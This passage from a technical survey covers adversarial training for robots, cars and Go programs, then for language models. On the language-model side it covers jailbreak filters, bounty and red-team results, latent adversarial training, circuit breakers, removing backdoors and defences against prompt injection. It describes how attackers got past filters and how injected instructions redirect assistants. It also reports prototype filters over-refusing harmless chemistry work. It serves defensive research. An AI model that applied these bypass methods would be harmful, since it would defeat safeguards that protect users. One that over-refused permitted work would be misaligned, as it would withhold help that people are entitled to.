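The developer decides what the opponent may change. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the opponent can alter a humanoid's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its commands and the strength of its motors, within the same limits used for randomization. The opponent is penalized for every time step it attacks, so it learns to hold off on flat ground and attack as the robot starts to climb stairs. Opponents that attacked all the time made the controller overcautious. When the penalty was too high, the opponent hardly attacked and the controller learned little.

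An opponent with no limit on its force ruins training, because it can always do more damage by pushing harder. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give their opponent a different goal, which is to maximize

(total cost to the controller) / (total squared force).

Doubling every force makes the denominator four times as large, so the opponent gains only if the cost rises more than fourfold. On a simulated double pendulum, the resulting controller had a lower cost than the other methods at every force level tested, including one beyond the training range. It also did best on eight of nine combinations of changed masses, although the opponent had never changed a mass. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum.

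The opponent's strength can also change which strategy the controller learns. In *LiRA* (2024), the opponent's strength adjusted automatically while a real walking robot learned to respond to virtual forces. The disturbances were weak at first, and the robot learned to stiffen its legs and stay in place. After training with stronger ones, it relaxed its legs and stepped in the direction of the push.

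Shi and colleagues based their limits on field experience. Motion capture showed that ANYmal's estimate of its own orientation can be wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, so they let the opponent falsify the orientation reading by up to 3°. They also limited how fast the false readings could change, because an unrestricted opponent flips between extremes, which real sensor errors seldom do.

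Their opponent earns its reward by making the robot fall. When they instead rewarded it for lowering the controller's reward, as in the formula above, it failed to topple the robot. Much of a walking controller's reward comes from following speed commands accurately, so the opponent can earn a high reward by making the robot walk badly without making it fall.

### An opponent that learns an impossible manoeuvre

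Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s, and another car is 15 metres ahead in the next lane at the same speed. The first car's controller takes half a second to react and can brake at 8 m/s². From a speed of v m/s, the car needs 0.5v + v²/16 metres to stop, which is 35 metres at 20 m/s.

If the simulator lets the opponent set the other car's position directly, the opponent will learn to jump sideways into the lane and stop dead. The controller then has 15 metres to stop in and needs 35. Reacting quickly after the jump isn't enough, so the controller has to slow down in advance. The highest speed from which it can stop in 15 metres is 12 m/s (the solution to 0.5v + v²/16 = 15), so it learns to slow to that speed whenever a car is in position to do this. It doesn't learn to notice a car drifting towards its lane, because this opponent never drifts.

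Now suppose that a lane change must take at least two seconds and that the other car can also brake at no more than 8 m/s². The other car needs 25 metres to stop, which gives the controller 15 + 25 = 40 metres. At full speed the controller stops with 5 metres to spare, so the first manoeuvre is no longer dangerous. The opponent does better by cutting in only 8 metres ahead, which leaves the controller 33 metres. The controller would crash if it waited for the brake lights, but it can stop in time if it notices the drift after half a second and slows at just 1 m/s² for the rest of the lane change. It therefore keeps its speed and learns to watch nearby cars.

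A limit can also be too strict. If the other car is limited to braking at 3 m/s², a controller that can brake at 8 m/s² needs a gap of only about 0.6 metres. It could learn to tailgate without ever being penalised in training.

### Dangerous traffic from recorded drives

Writing such limits by hand for every junction would take too long. Closed-loop adversarial training instead learns from recorded traffic which movements are plausible. "Closed-loop" means that the developer keeps generating new attacks against the current driving policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, started from 500 nine-second scenes that Waymo had recorded. Their loop has five steps:

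1. Pick a scene and keep its first second as recorded.
2. Ask a traffic-prediction model for 32 paths that one other car might take over the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
3. Compare each path with the driving policy's last five runs through the scene to see where they would collide.
4. Choose the path with the highest product of its probability and its chance of collision.
5. Run the policy against that path, update the policy and pick another scene.

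The product in step 4 keeps the attack plausible. A path with a probability of 0.2 that hits one of five equally likely runs scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A path with a probability of 0.01 that hits all five scores 0.01, so the method picks the likelier path even though it causes fewer crashes. The full score also slightly favours early collisions, since predictions become less reliable with time.

The table gives results on 100 scenes that Zhang, Li and colleagues kept out of training. In the attacked scenes, CAT generated new attacks against each trained policy.

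| Traffic used in training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, attacked traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Stored attacks helped less than fresh ones, as they did for classifiers. The hand-written rules reduced crashes but made the policy overcautious, so it covered less of its route, much like the controller that faced the jumping car. The attacked scenes favour the CAT-trained policy because it was trained against the same generator, so its lower crash rate in recorded traffic is the more convincing result.

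CAT's opponent looks only for collisions, and it follows a path fixed in advance even if the driving policy avoids it. In *SEAL* (2024), the opponent reacts during the scene. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, whose opponent tries to lower the driving policy's whole reward, so it also learns to force the car off the road or make it stall at a junction. It ideally chooses a path Y with probability

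p(Y) ∝ p_traffic(Y) · exp( −J(Y) / τ ),

where p_traffic comes from the prediction model and J is the driving policy's expected reward. Virtual alternative training weights false sensor readings in the same way. With τ near zero, the opponent almost always chose the worst path and probably overwhelmed the policy early in training, and with τ = 5 its attacks were almost random. A value of 0.1 worked best. ADV-0 also retrains the path generator as the driving policy improves, because the policy's remaining weaknesses become too rare for the original generator to produce.

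The next table gives crash rates, averaged over six learning algorithms, for policies trained on one kind of traffic and tested on another. SAGE is another attack generator.

| Trained on | Recorded | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
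| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Policies trained on attacks crashed less often in every column, including against generators they had never faced, so some robustness carries over between opponents. Training on CAT gave no special advantage against CAT. But in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which introduced SAGE, the CAT-trained policy had the lowest collision rate against CAT's attacks, and its performance dropped more against other attacks than the SAGE-trained policy's.

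The ADV-0 paper also tested its policies on dangerous scenes from real recordings, such as near-collisions and violent braking. When other cars reacted to it, the ADV-0 policy came within an average of 0.99 seconds of a collision at its closest, compared with 0.83 for CAT and 0.59 for training on recorded traffic. The dangers in these scenes were accidental, and the driving was still simulated.

A proof in the same paper gives a lower limit on reward in real traffic:

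J_real ≥ J_attacked − [ √2 γ V_max / (1 − γ) ] · √D.

V_max is the largest possible value, and D is the average KL divergence between the opponent's paths and normal ones. Like SAFER's cost limits, the formula is numerically weak. If γ is 0.99, the amount subtracted exceeds V_max once D is above about 0.00005. The formula is mainly useful as a reason to keep the opponent close to real traffic.

Staying close to real traffic also limits which attackers the method prepares for. The prediction model learned from ordinary drivers, so it assigns low probability to anything only a malicious driver would do. CAT and ADV-0 train a car to cope with careless or aggressive drivers, but someone deliberately trying to cause a crash may behave differently.

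### From the simulator to physical robots

All the driving results above come from simulators. Researchers have tested hardened controllers on physical robots more often, and two studies allow a comparison. Zhang, Cao and colleagues sent a Unitree G1 humanoid over slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, 20 times each. Shi and colleagues fed false orientation readings and misleading speed commands to a real ANYmal on flat ground.

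| Controller and test | In simulation | On the robot | Physical disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, trained with randomization | 94.4% success under random disturbances | 64 of 100 crossings | Accidental |
| G1, trained against an opponent | 97.4% success under random disturbances | 90 of 100 crossings | Accidental |
| ANYmal, original, readings wrong by up to 2° | Stays up | Stays up | Adversarial |
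| ANYmal, original, readings wrong by up to 3° | Falls | Loses its balance | Adversarial |
| ANYmal, fine-tuned, readings wrong by up to 5° | Stays up | Stays up | Adversarial |

For the G1, the simulated tests ranked the two controllers correctly but predicted the size of the gap between them poorly. In simulation, their success rates differed by three percentage points under random disturbances, but against the trained opponent the first controller never succeeded and the second succeeded 95.7% of the time. On the physical robot, the gap was 26 points, with the largest gain on stairs, where successes rose from 9 to 17 out of 20. The simulated and physical tests used different tasks, so the drop from 94.4% in simulation to 64% on the robot can't be attributed to simulator error alone. Nobody attacked the physical robot, so its results are evidence of robustness to rough ground, not to adversaries.

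ANYmal's results come closer to what a defender needs, since the physical attack was deliberate and the simulator predicted its outcome at each size reported. Shi and colleagues had fine-tuned the controller with a 5% chance of meeting the opponent instead of random disturbances. New opponents trained against the fine-tuned controller failed to topple it, even when an operator added disturbances by hand. But the physical attack was narrow, because the team could not reproduce the simulated forces on the real robot and considered 5° the largest realistic error.

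A success count can also leave out problems that didn't appear in simulation. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a policy trained in simulation got a real humanoid to its feet in all ten attempts. Afterwards the joints oscillated rapidly, and the operators stepped in as a precaution.

Developers can reduce the gap between the simulator and the real machine with data recorded from the machine without attacking it. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) adjusts a simulator until its joint readings and actions have the same overall distribution as the robot's. The simulated and real runs needn't match moment by moment, so the method needs no motion capture. With less than five minutes of data from a real robot, it substantially reduced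 how far the robot drifted off course. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) fits a learned model of the robot's physics to recorded runs, then retrains the policy entirely inside that model.

### Go, where the simulator is exact

When a controller trained against a simulated opponent fails on a real robot, the simulator may have been wrong, or the real disturbance may have differed from anything the opponent did. The first explanation doesn't apply to the board game Go, because a program that applies the rules simulates the game perfectly. Robustness also seems easy to achieve in Go, since Go programs learn by playing against themselves and are far stronger than any human.

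Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and learning only from the attacker's moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its parameters. KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches, measured in "visits" per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting.

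The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

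In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, a May 2023 network trained this way and playing without search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still using a slightly different form of the ring attack.

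In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences. They trained attackers against two later KataGo networks, which had received more than twice as much of this retraining. They also ran nine rounds of training an attacker and KataGo in turn, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest attacker. To test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness, they trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer. The table gives the attacker's win rates.

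| Program | Attacker that already existed | Attacker trained against the program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Not reported | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Retraining did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's 65% win rate against the December 2023 network falls to 27% at 65,536 visits. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. That attacker used less than 5% of the computing that went into the program's entire training.

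Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Each round protects mainly against the attacks already found, so a real attacker could still succeed by finding one more.

KataGo failed to generalize from one ring to another. The rings vary in size and in the stones inside them, and human players find them all about equally easy to handle. The attackers could only make legal moves, so neither an inaccurate simulator nor a badly chosen perturbation set can explain these results. Even a perfect simulator would therefore not be enough to make a robot or a car robust.

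Go may still be harder than some physical problems. ANYmal's attackers could falsify a few readings by a few degrees, whereas a Go attacker can plan over hundreds of moves. This could explain why fine-tuning protected the robot against new attackers but didn't protect Go programs, although Shi and colleagues also trained far fewer attackers than the Go teams did.

### Detecting a simulator exploit or a memorized opponent

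An opponent that exploits a simulator's errors will usually stop working when those errors change. The simplest check is to save its disturbances and replay them in a second physics engine, since *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* reports notable differences between engines even for rigid bodies. The replay should include small shifts in timing and force, because the simulated motions will diverge over a long run even if both engines are accurate. If the robot falls in the original engine but never in the second, the opponent is probably exploiting an error in the original.

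The defender can also compare the opponent's disturbances with real measurements, as Shi and colleagues did with orientation errors, and look for speeds or jumps that no recording contains. If an attack passes this check, the defender can then run it at reduced strength on a physical test machine with an automatic stop.

The controller's apparent improvement also needs checking, preferably by having the controller drive in a different simulator. In *CriticalScenes*, training on dangerous scenes made the driving model UniAD much better at predicting safe paths in such scenes, but its safety improved only modestly when it drove in a separate simulator.

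Shi and colleagues deliberately overfitted a robot's controller to one opponent. They trained an opponent that could push the robot to one side only, then fine-tuned the controller against it. A new opponent that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes in the direction that training had left out. Tests against the first opponent would not have revealed this weakness.

A defender can look for the same problem by training several controllers against different opponents and testing every controller against every opponent, as in the driving table. A controller that does best against its own opponent and clearly worse against the others has probably memorized that opponent. Training against a group of opponents can help, but the results can depend on which ones are updated. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) got good results by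 updating only the most damaging opponents in the group at each step. When it updated all of them, the controller did badly even against the worst opponent in its own training group.

A controller that passes this test may still have a weakness that all the opponents missed, so the defender also needs to train new attackers against the finished controller. Where these attackers start their training can affect which weaknesses they find. Tseng and colleagues started some of their new attackers from an early version of the original attacker, before it had learned the ring attack, to encourage them to explore. One of them found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

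## Training language models and their filters on machine-written attacks

An attacker in Go has at most 361 points on which to place a stone, but a person attacking a chat model can send any text, so the defender needs another way to decide which attacks to train on.

### What replaces ε in text

A limit like ε does not suit text, because a translation can change every word and keep the meaning, while adding one word can reverse the correct response. For example, the rules behind Anthropic's filters permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

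Text also reaches the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it can't be changed by less than a whole token. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that this rules out using gradients directly to generate attacks.

Researchers have still built a close counterpart of image adversarial training. R2D2 uses gradients to guide its search for text to append to a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse the result. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained this way with an ordinary safety-trained version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. With the kind of attack R2D2 trains on, harmful requests succeeded 7.8% of the time against the R2D2 model and 88.7% of the time against the ordinary one. With PAIR, in which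 a second language model keeps rewriting the request, the rates were 59.9% and 69.5%. Image classifiers trained on pixel attacks were similarly weak against other kinds of attack. R2D2 also needs far more computation than ordinary refusal training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimate that it takes 6,558 times as many passes through the network.

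Defenders have two main alternatives. They can describe the forbidden content in written rules and have a model generate examples of it, or they can leave the text unchanged and perturb the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use rules and generated examples. Sharma and colleagues built them in six steps:

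1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and permits explanations of school chemistry.
2. Have a language model that has not learned to refuse write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Vary the wording and keep the labels. The variations include translations, paraphrases and the styles of known jailbreaks, alone and in combination.
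4. Add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers.
5. Train one filter on users' messages and another on the model's answers.
6. Set the thresholds at which the filters block, so that they catch as many attacks as possible without stopping too many harmless conversations.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones. Adding examples of them to the training data improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the filter could then use a lower blocking threshold. If a filter gives chemistry homework a danger score of 0.8, the threshold has to be above 0.8 to avoid blocking it, and every attack that scores below the threshold also gets through. Once the filter has learned to give homework a low score, the threshold can be lowered to block more of those attacks.

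The harmless pool in step 4 came from contractors, not from customer conversations. The team set the thresholds using public datasets, including WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It used real traffic only to measure how often the finished filters blocked harmless requests.

Rewording a request can change its meaning and make its label wrong. For the test attacks, the team compared the answers to the original and reworded requests and discarded the reworded version if the answers had too little in common. This check limits changes in meaning, roughly as ε limits changes to an image.

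For an early prototype, the team also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asked it to write new ones. These examples improved the prototype, but the team left them out of the later version because the same process also produced supposedly harmless examples that were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the filter. Sharma and colleagues warn that adding poor attack examples can make a classifier worse.

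The filter on answers has to act before the answer is complete. After each token, it predicts whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If s_t is its score after token t, training uses the prediction

p_t = (1 − ω) s_t + ω max(s₁, …, s_t),

and ω rises from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. The maximum reflects how the filter works in practice. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the filter blocks at 0.7, the later 0.2 can't undo the block. But a maximum passes the training signal to only one token, which can make training unstable, so the team started with the plain scores. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the filter stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of cases, after harmful information had already appeared.

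### Anthropic's test on synthetic attacks

Anthropic tested the later version of the filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written attacks that sought information about chemical weapons. Without the filters, 86% of the attacks succeeded. With them, 4.4% succeeded according to the company's summary, and less than 5% according to Sharma and colleagues. The filters required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference.

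The same company wrote the training attacks and the test attacks, which makes this a favourable test. Sharma and colleagues did include 5,681 attempts that used variations absent from training, some of them designed to get past filters. But they also appear to have used their jailbreak data to choose the thresholds, which would slightly inflate the result.

Refusals rose only slightly on average, but more for chemists. The filters blocked 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations in addition to those the model itself refused. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% of those in an easier exam. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

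### The bounty and the public demonstration

Before that test, Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against the prototype. Participants had to use a single method to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This programme was separate from the $25,000 bounty mentioned earlier, and Anthropic ran it with HackerOne, a company that organizes such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total.

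None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reached that level on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five questions.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success is weak evidence that a usable filter would also work. The marking, however, made the prototype look weaker than it was. In the most successful reports, attackers tended to reword a question until it was nearly harmless, or to draw out very long answers that happened to match many items on the marking list. Some of the answers that earned bounties would therefore have been of little use to a weapon-maker. The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error, which had let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged the answer.

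To estimate how much partly useful answers would help, Sharma and colleagues imagined someone who needs help with 50 steps in a row. They assumed a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed that 60% of answers would be fully detailed and the rest half-detailed. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 is about 0.0002%, compared with 7.7% if every answer were fully detailed. This probably exaggerates the protection, since a real person could ask again after a failed step.

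In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week, in a test with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

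The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the filters during the week. But a real attacker could continue beyond seven days. Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes the universal jailbreak to a bug bounty. The prototype's bounty produced no universal jailbreak, so the company presumably means the demonstration, which also paid prizes.

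### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the original pair of filters with a context-reading filter called an "exchange classifier", which took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, the team put a lighter filter in front to screen everything and pass on only suspicious conversations. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a sensitive topic, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

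In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. It has to give a score after every token, but the training data has only one label for each conversation. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% prediction on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The team therefore weighted each token's error by

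w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ),

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and the sum runs over the whole conversation. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last token gets 98.7% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weights put most of the penalty on any confident false alarm.

About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the exchange classifier, and the final decision combines its score with the probe's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

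Anthropic's red-teamers tested four designs. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Cost relative to the old pair | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
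| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This result isn't enough to show that the final design is safer than the others. At the old pair's rate, its 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence for reading answers in context is better. The three designs that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. The comparison is still rough, because the questions, rewards and guarded models changed between tests.

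A bounty also draws only some of the people who might attack a system. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the 2025 system to 0.05% with the final design. The new architecture accounts for less of this drop than the announcement suggests, because when the team rebuilt the old pair of filters for comparison, the refusal rate on real traffic was only 0.073%. The reduction in computation is much clearer, because the new design adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original filters.

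### Perturbing activations instead of text

A filter leaves the guarded model as vulnerable as before. Latent adversarial training tries to make the model itself harder to attack. It treats the network as two parts, with f turning the text x into activations and g turning those activations into an output. Casper and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of E [ max L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over every δ of length at most ε.

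This objective is the same as the one for images, except that the perturbation is applied to the network's activations instead of its input. Activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent works as it does for images. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ε has no clear meaning here and is hard to choose in a principled way.

The method doesn't need an example of a future attack because many different texts can lead to similar activations. If a new jailbreak works by pushing the model into a state where it complies, training in that state may protect the model whatever words the attacker uses. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives a similar rationale. This rationale remains a hypothesis, since an attack might work through activations that the search never reached. Some of the perturbed activations also can't come from any text, just as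 some of the altered features that malware defenders train on can't occur in a working program.

The results of latent training on unseen attacks vary by task. Casper and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on 18 kinds of attack absent from training. They measured the area under a curve that plots accuracy on attacked images against accuracy on clean ones, and latent training improved it by 68% more than pixel training did. They also tested a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, using attacks people had written. There, latent training's advantage over perturbing the model's numerical word representations was only 1.1%. They did not test jailbreaks.

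Sheshadri and colleagues used a more targeted version, in which an algorithm searches for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most likely and the model learns to refuse despite it. Language models wrote the harmful requests, the harmful answers and the refusals. The team tested the open model Llama-3-8B with plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, none of which were included in training. The average attack success rate was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training and 1.8% after adding the perturbations. Against PAIR, one of the jailbreaks, refusal training alone raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while adding the perturbations lowered it to 3.3%.

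That version also perturbed the word representations at the model's input, so the deeper perturbations may not account for all of the improvement. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The team could still find jailbreaks by hand.

Backdoors are a cleaner test of whether the method can work without examples of the attack. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the harmful behaviour from five backdoored language models without using the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning had little effect and in one case strengthened the backdoor. Fine-tuning with perturbed activations greatly reduced the harmful behaviour in all five models.

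### Training examples for circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues also work on activations, but without searching for an attack. They fine-tune a model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations required to continue that text. Their "circuit breaker set" consists of synthetic harmful content, and their "retain set" consists mainly of ordinary conversations. If a model already refuses harmful requests, its refusal keeps it out of the states the training is meant to disrupt, so they delete the request and keep the harmful answer. For such models, they also include refusals in the retain set so that the model keeps its ability to refuse.

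If h is the original model's activation on a piece of text and h′ is the new model's, the loss is

c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖h − h′‖ on retained text.

The first term is zero once the two activations are at right angles, and the second keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

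On Llama-3-8B, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten kinds of test, although the team had trained on none of the attacks. Training on one category of harm protected better against similar categories than against dissimilar ones, so the defender still has to foresee what attackers will ask for, but not the methods they will use. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later reached 100% success by modifying one of the attacks, an attack that requires access to the model's internals.

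### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

Prompt injection affects assistants that read web pages, emails or files for a user. The model should follow instructions from the user and developer and treat everything else as information, which is a simpler rule than the one for weapons questions. The training examples therefore do not need to contain anything dangerous, and can use any instruction that appears in a web page, email or file.

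In *StruQ* (2024), a program puts the trusted prompt and the outside data in separate marked sections before they reach the model. The training examples are ordinary pairs of instructions and answers, some with a second instruction added to the data section. The correct answer stays the same, so the model learns to follow only the instruction in the prompt.

SecAlign, a later method, adds an example of what not to do. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe each training example as having three parts:

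- **Input.** A user's instruction, with data into which the developer has inserted an instruction from an unrelated example.
- **Preferred answer.** A response to the user's instruction alone.
- **Rejected answer.** A response to the inserted instruction.

For instance, the user might ask for a recipe and supply a text that should contain only the name of a dish but also asks about history. The preferred answer is the recipe, and the rejected one is the history. Training uses direct preference optimization, which minimizes

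−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ).

Here σ is the logistic function, π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and π₀ is the model before training. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than π₀ did. β controls how far the model may move from π₀.

Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign badly damaged larger models. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of tasks completed in AgentDojo, a test of assistants that use tools, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. This was partly because SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's own request.

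Meta-SecAlign changes the training by putting about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning of the data and using the original model's answers as the preferred and rejected answers. A model trained on its own answers completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks when every insertion was at the end of the data, and 84.5% when the position varied. On the SEP test, injected instructions succeeded in 36.2% of attempts when GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the training answers, compared with 4.0% when the original model wrote them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's different style, which the model learns to imitate instead of learning to ignore injections.

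The final 70B model lost at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight tests of usefulness. The success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another test of tool use. All the training examples were ordinary question-and-answer tasks, so the protection carried over to tool use and web browsing without examples of either. Usefulness on AgentDojo rose from 59.8% for the undefended model to 84.5%, but this gain is specific to Llama-3.3-70B and its cause is unclear. Three other models became slightly less useful on the same test.

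The insertions are stored examples, which were enough against fixed attacks. But injections that a gradient search had tailored to the trained model still succeeded 47.1% of the time, and Chen and colleagues say they have not solved prompt injection.

### Attackers that learn from the model

R2D2 updates its attacks by searching for new text at every stage of training. A language model can instead play the attacker, as the opponents in the driving and robot simulators did. The attacker proposes an injection, a copy of the assistant carries out its task, and a score measures how close the attack came to its goal. The attacker uses the score to improve its next attempt. The developer then trains the assistant to complete the user's task despite the successful injections, and the attacker starts again on the new version.

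*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini on machine-written attacks. Its automated red-teaming system generates injections designed to make the assistant send out a user's private information. The scenarios are artificial, so a successful attack exposes nobody's real data. The company tested defences against fixed attacks and then against adaptive ones. Next, it fine-tuned Gemini on the generated attacks, tested Gemini 2.5 against adaptive attacks again, and examined how the training combines with other defences.

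The score is hard to design. If it records only complete success, an attacker facing a well-defended assistant gets only failures and can't tell which attempt came closest. Google's Actor Critic attack instead uses a graded signal from the model under attack, but Google reports that it is difficult to optimize. A poor signal can make an assistant look robust when the attacker has merely failed to learn, much as uninformative gradients can make an image classifier look robust.

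An attacker model also tends to repeat attacks that have worked before, so training against it can leave other weaknesses unfixed, as nine rounds of training did with KataGo. Browsing agents present another problem because the attacker model is trained on constructed pages and tasks, while a real injection can appear on any page the agent visits.

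## Testing the result on a copy against attackers who adapt

To find the weaknesses that remain after training, the defender needs attackers that were not used in it. They can attack an isolated copy of the system without endangering anyone, because the copy has invented users, dummy accounts and no connection to real mail or payment systems.

The copy should include everything that stands between an attacker and the model, such as filters, tools and usage limits. Researchers often leave some of this out. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off the defences that surround Gemini to test the model by itself. This suits a comparison between models, but the owner of a product needs to test both the whole system, to see how well it protects users now, and the model alone, to see what protection remains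 if somebody gets past the filters.

### Four stages of testing

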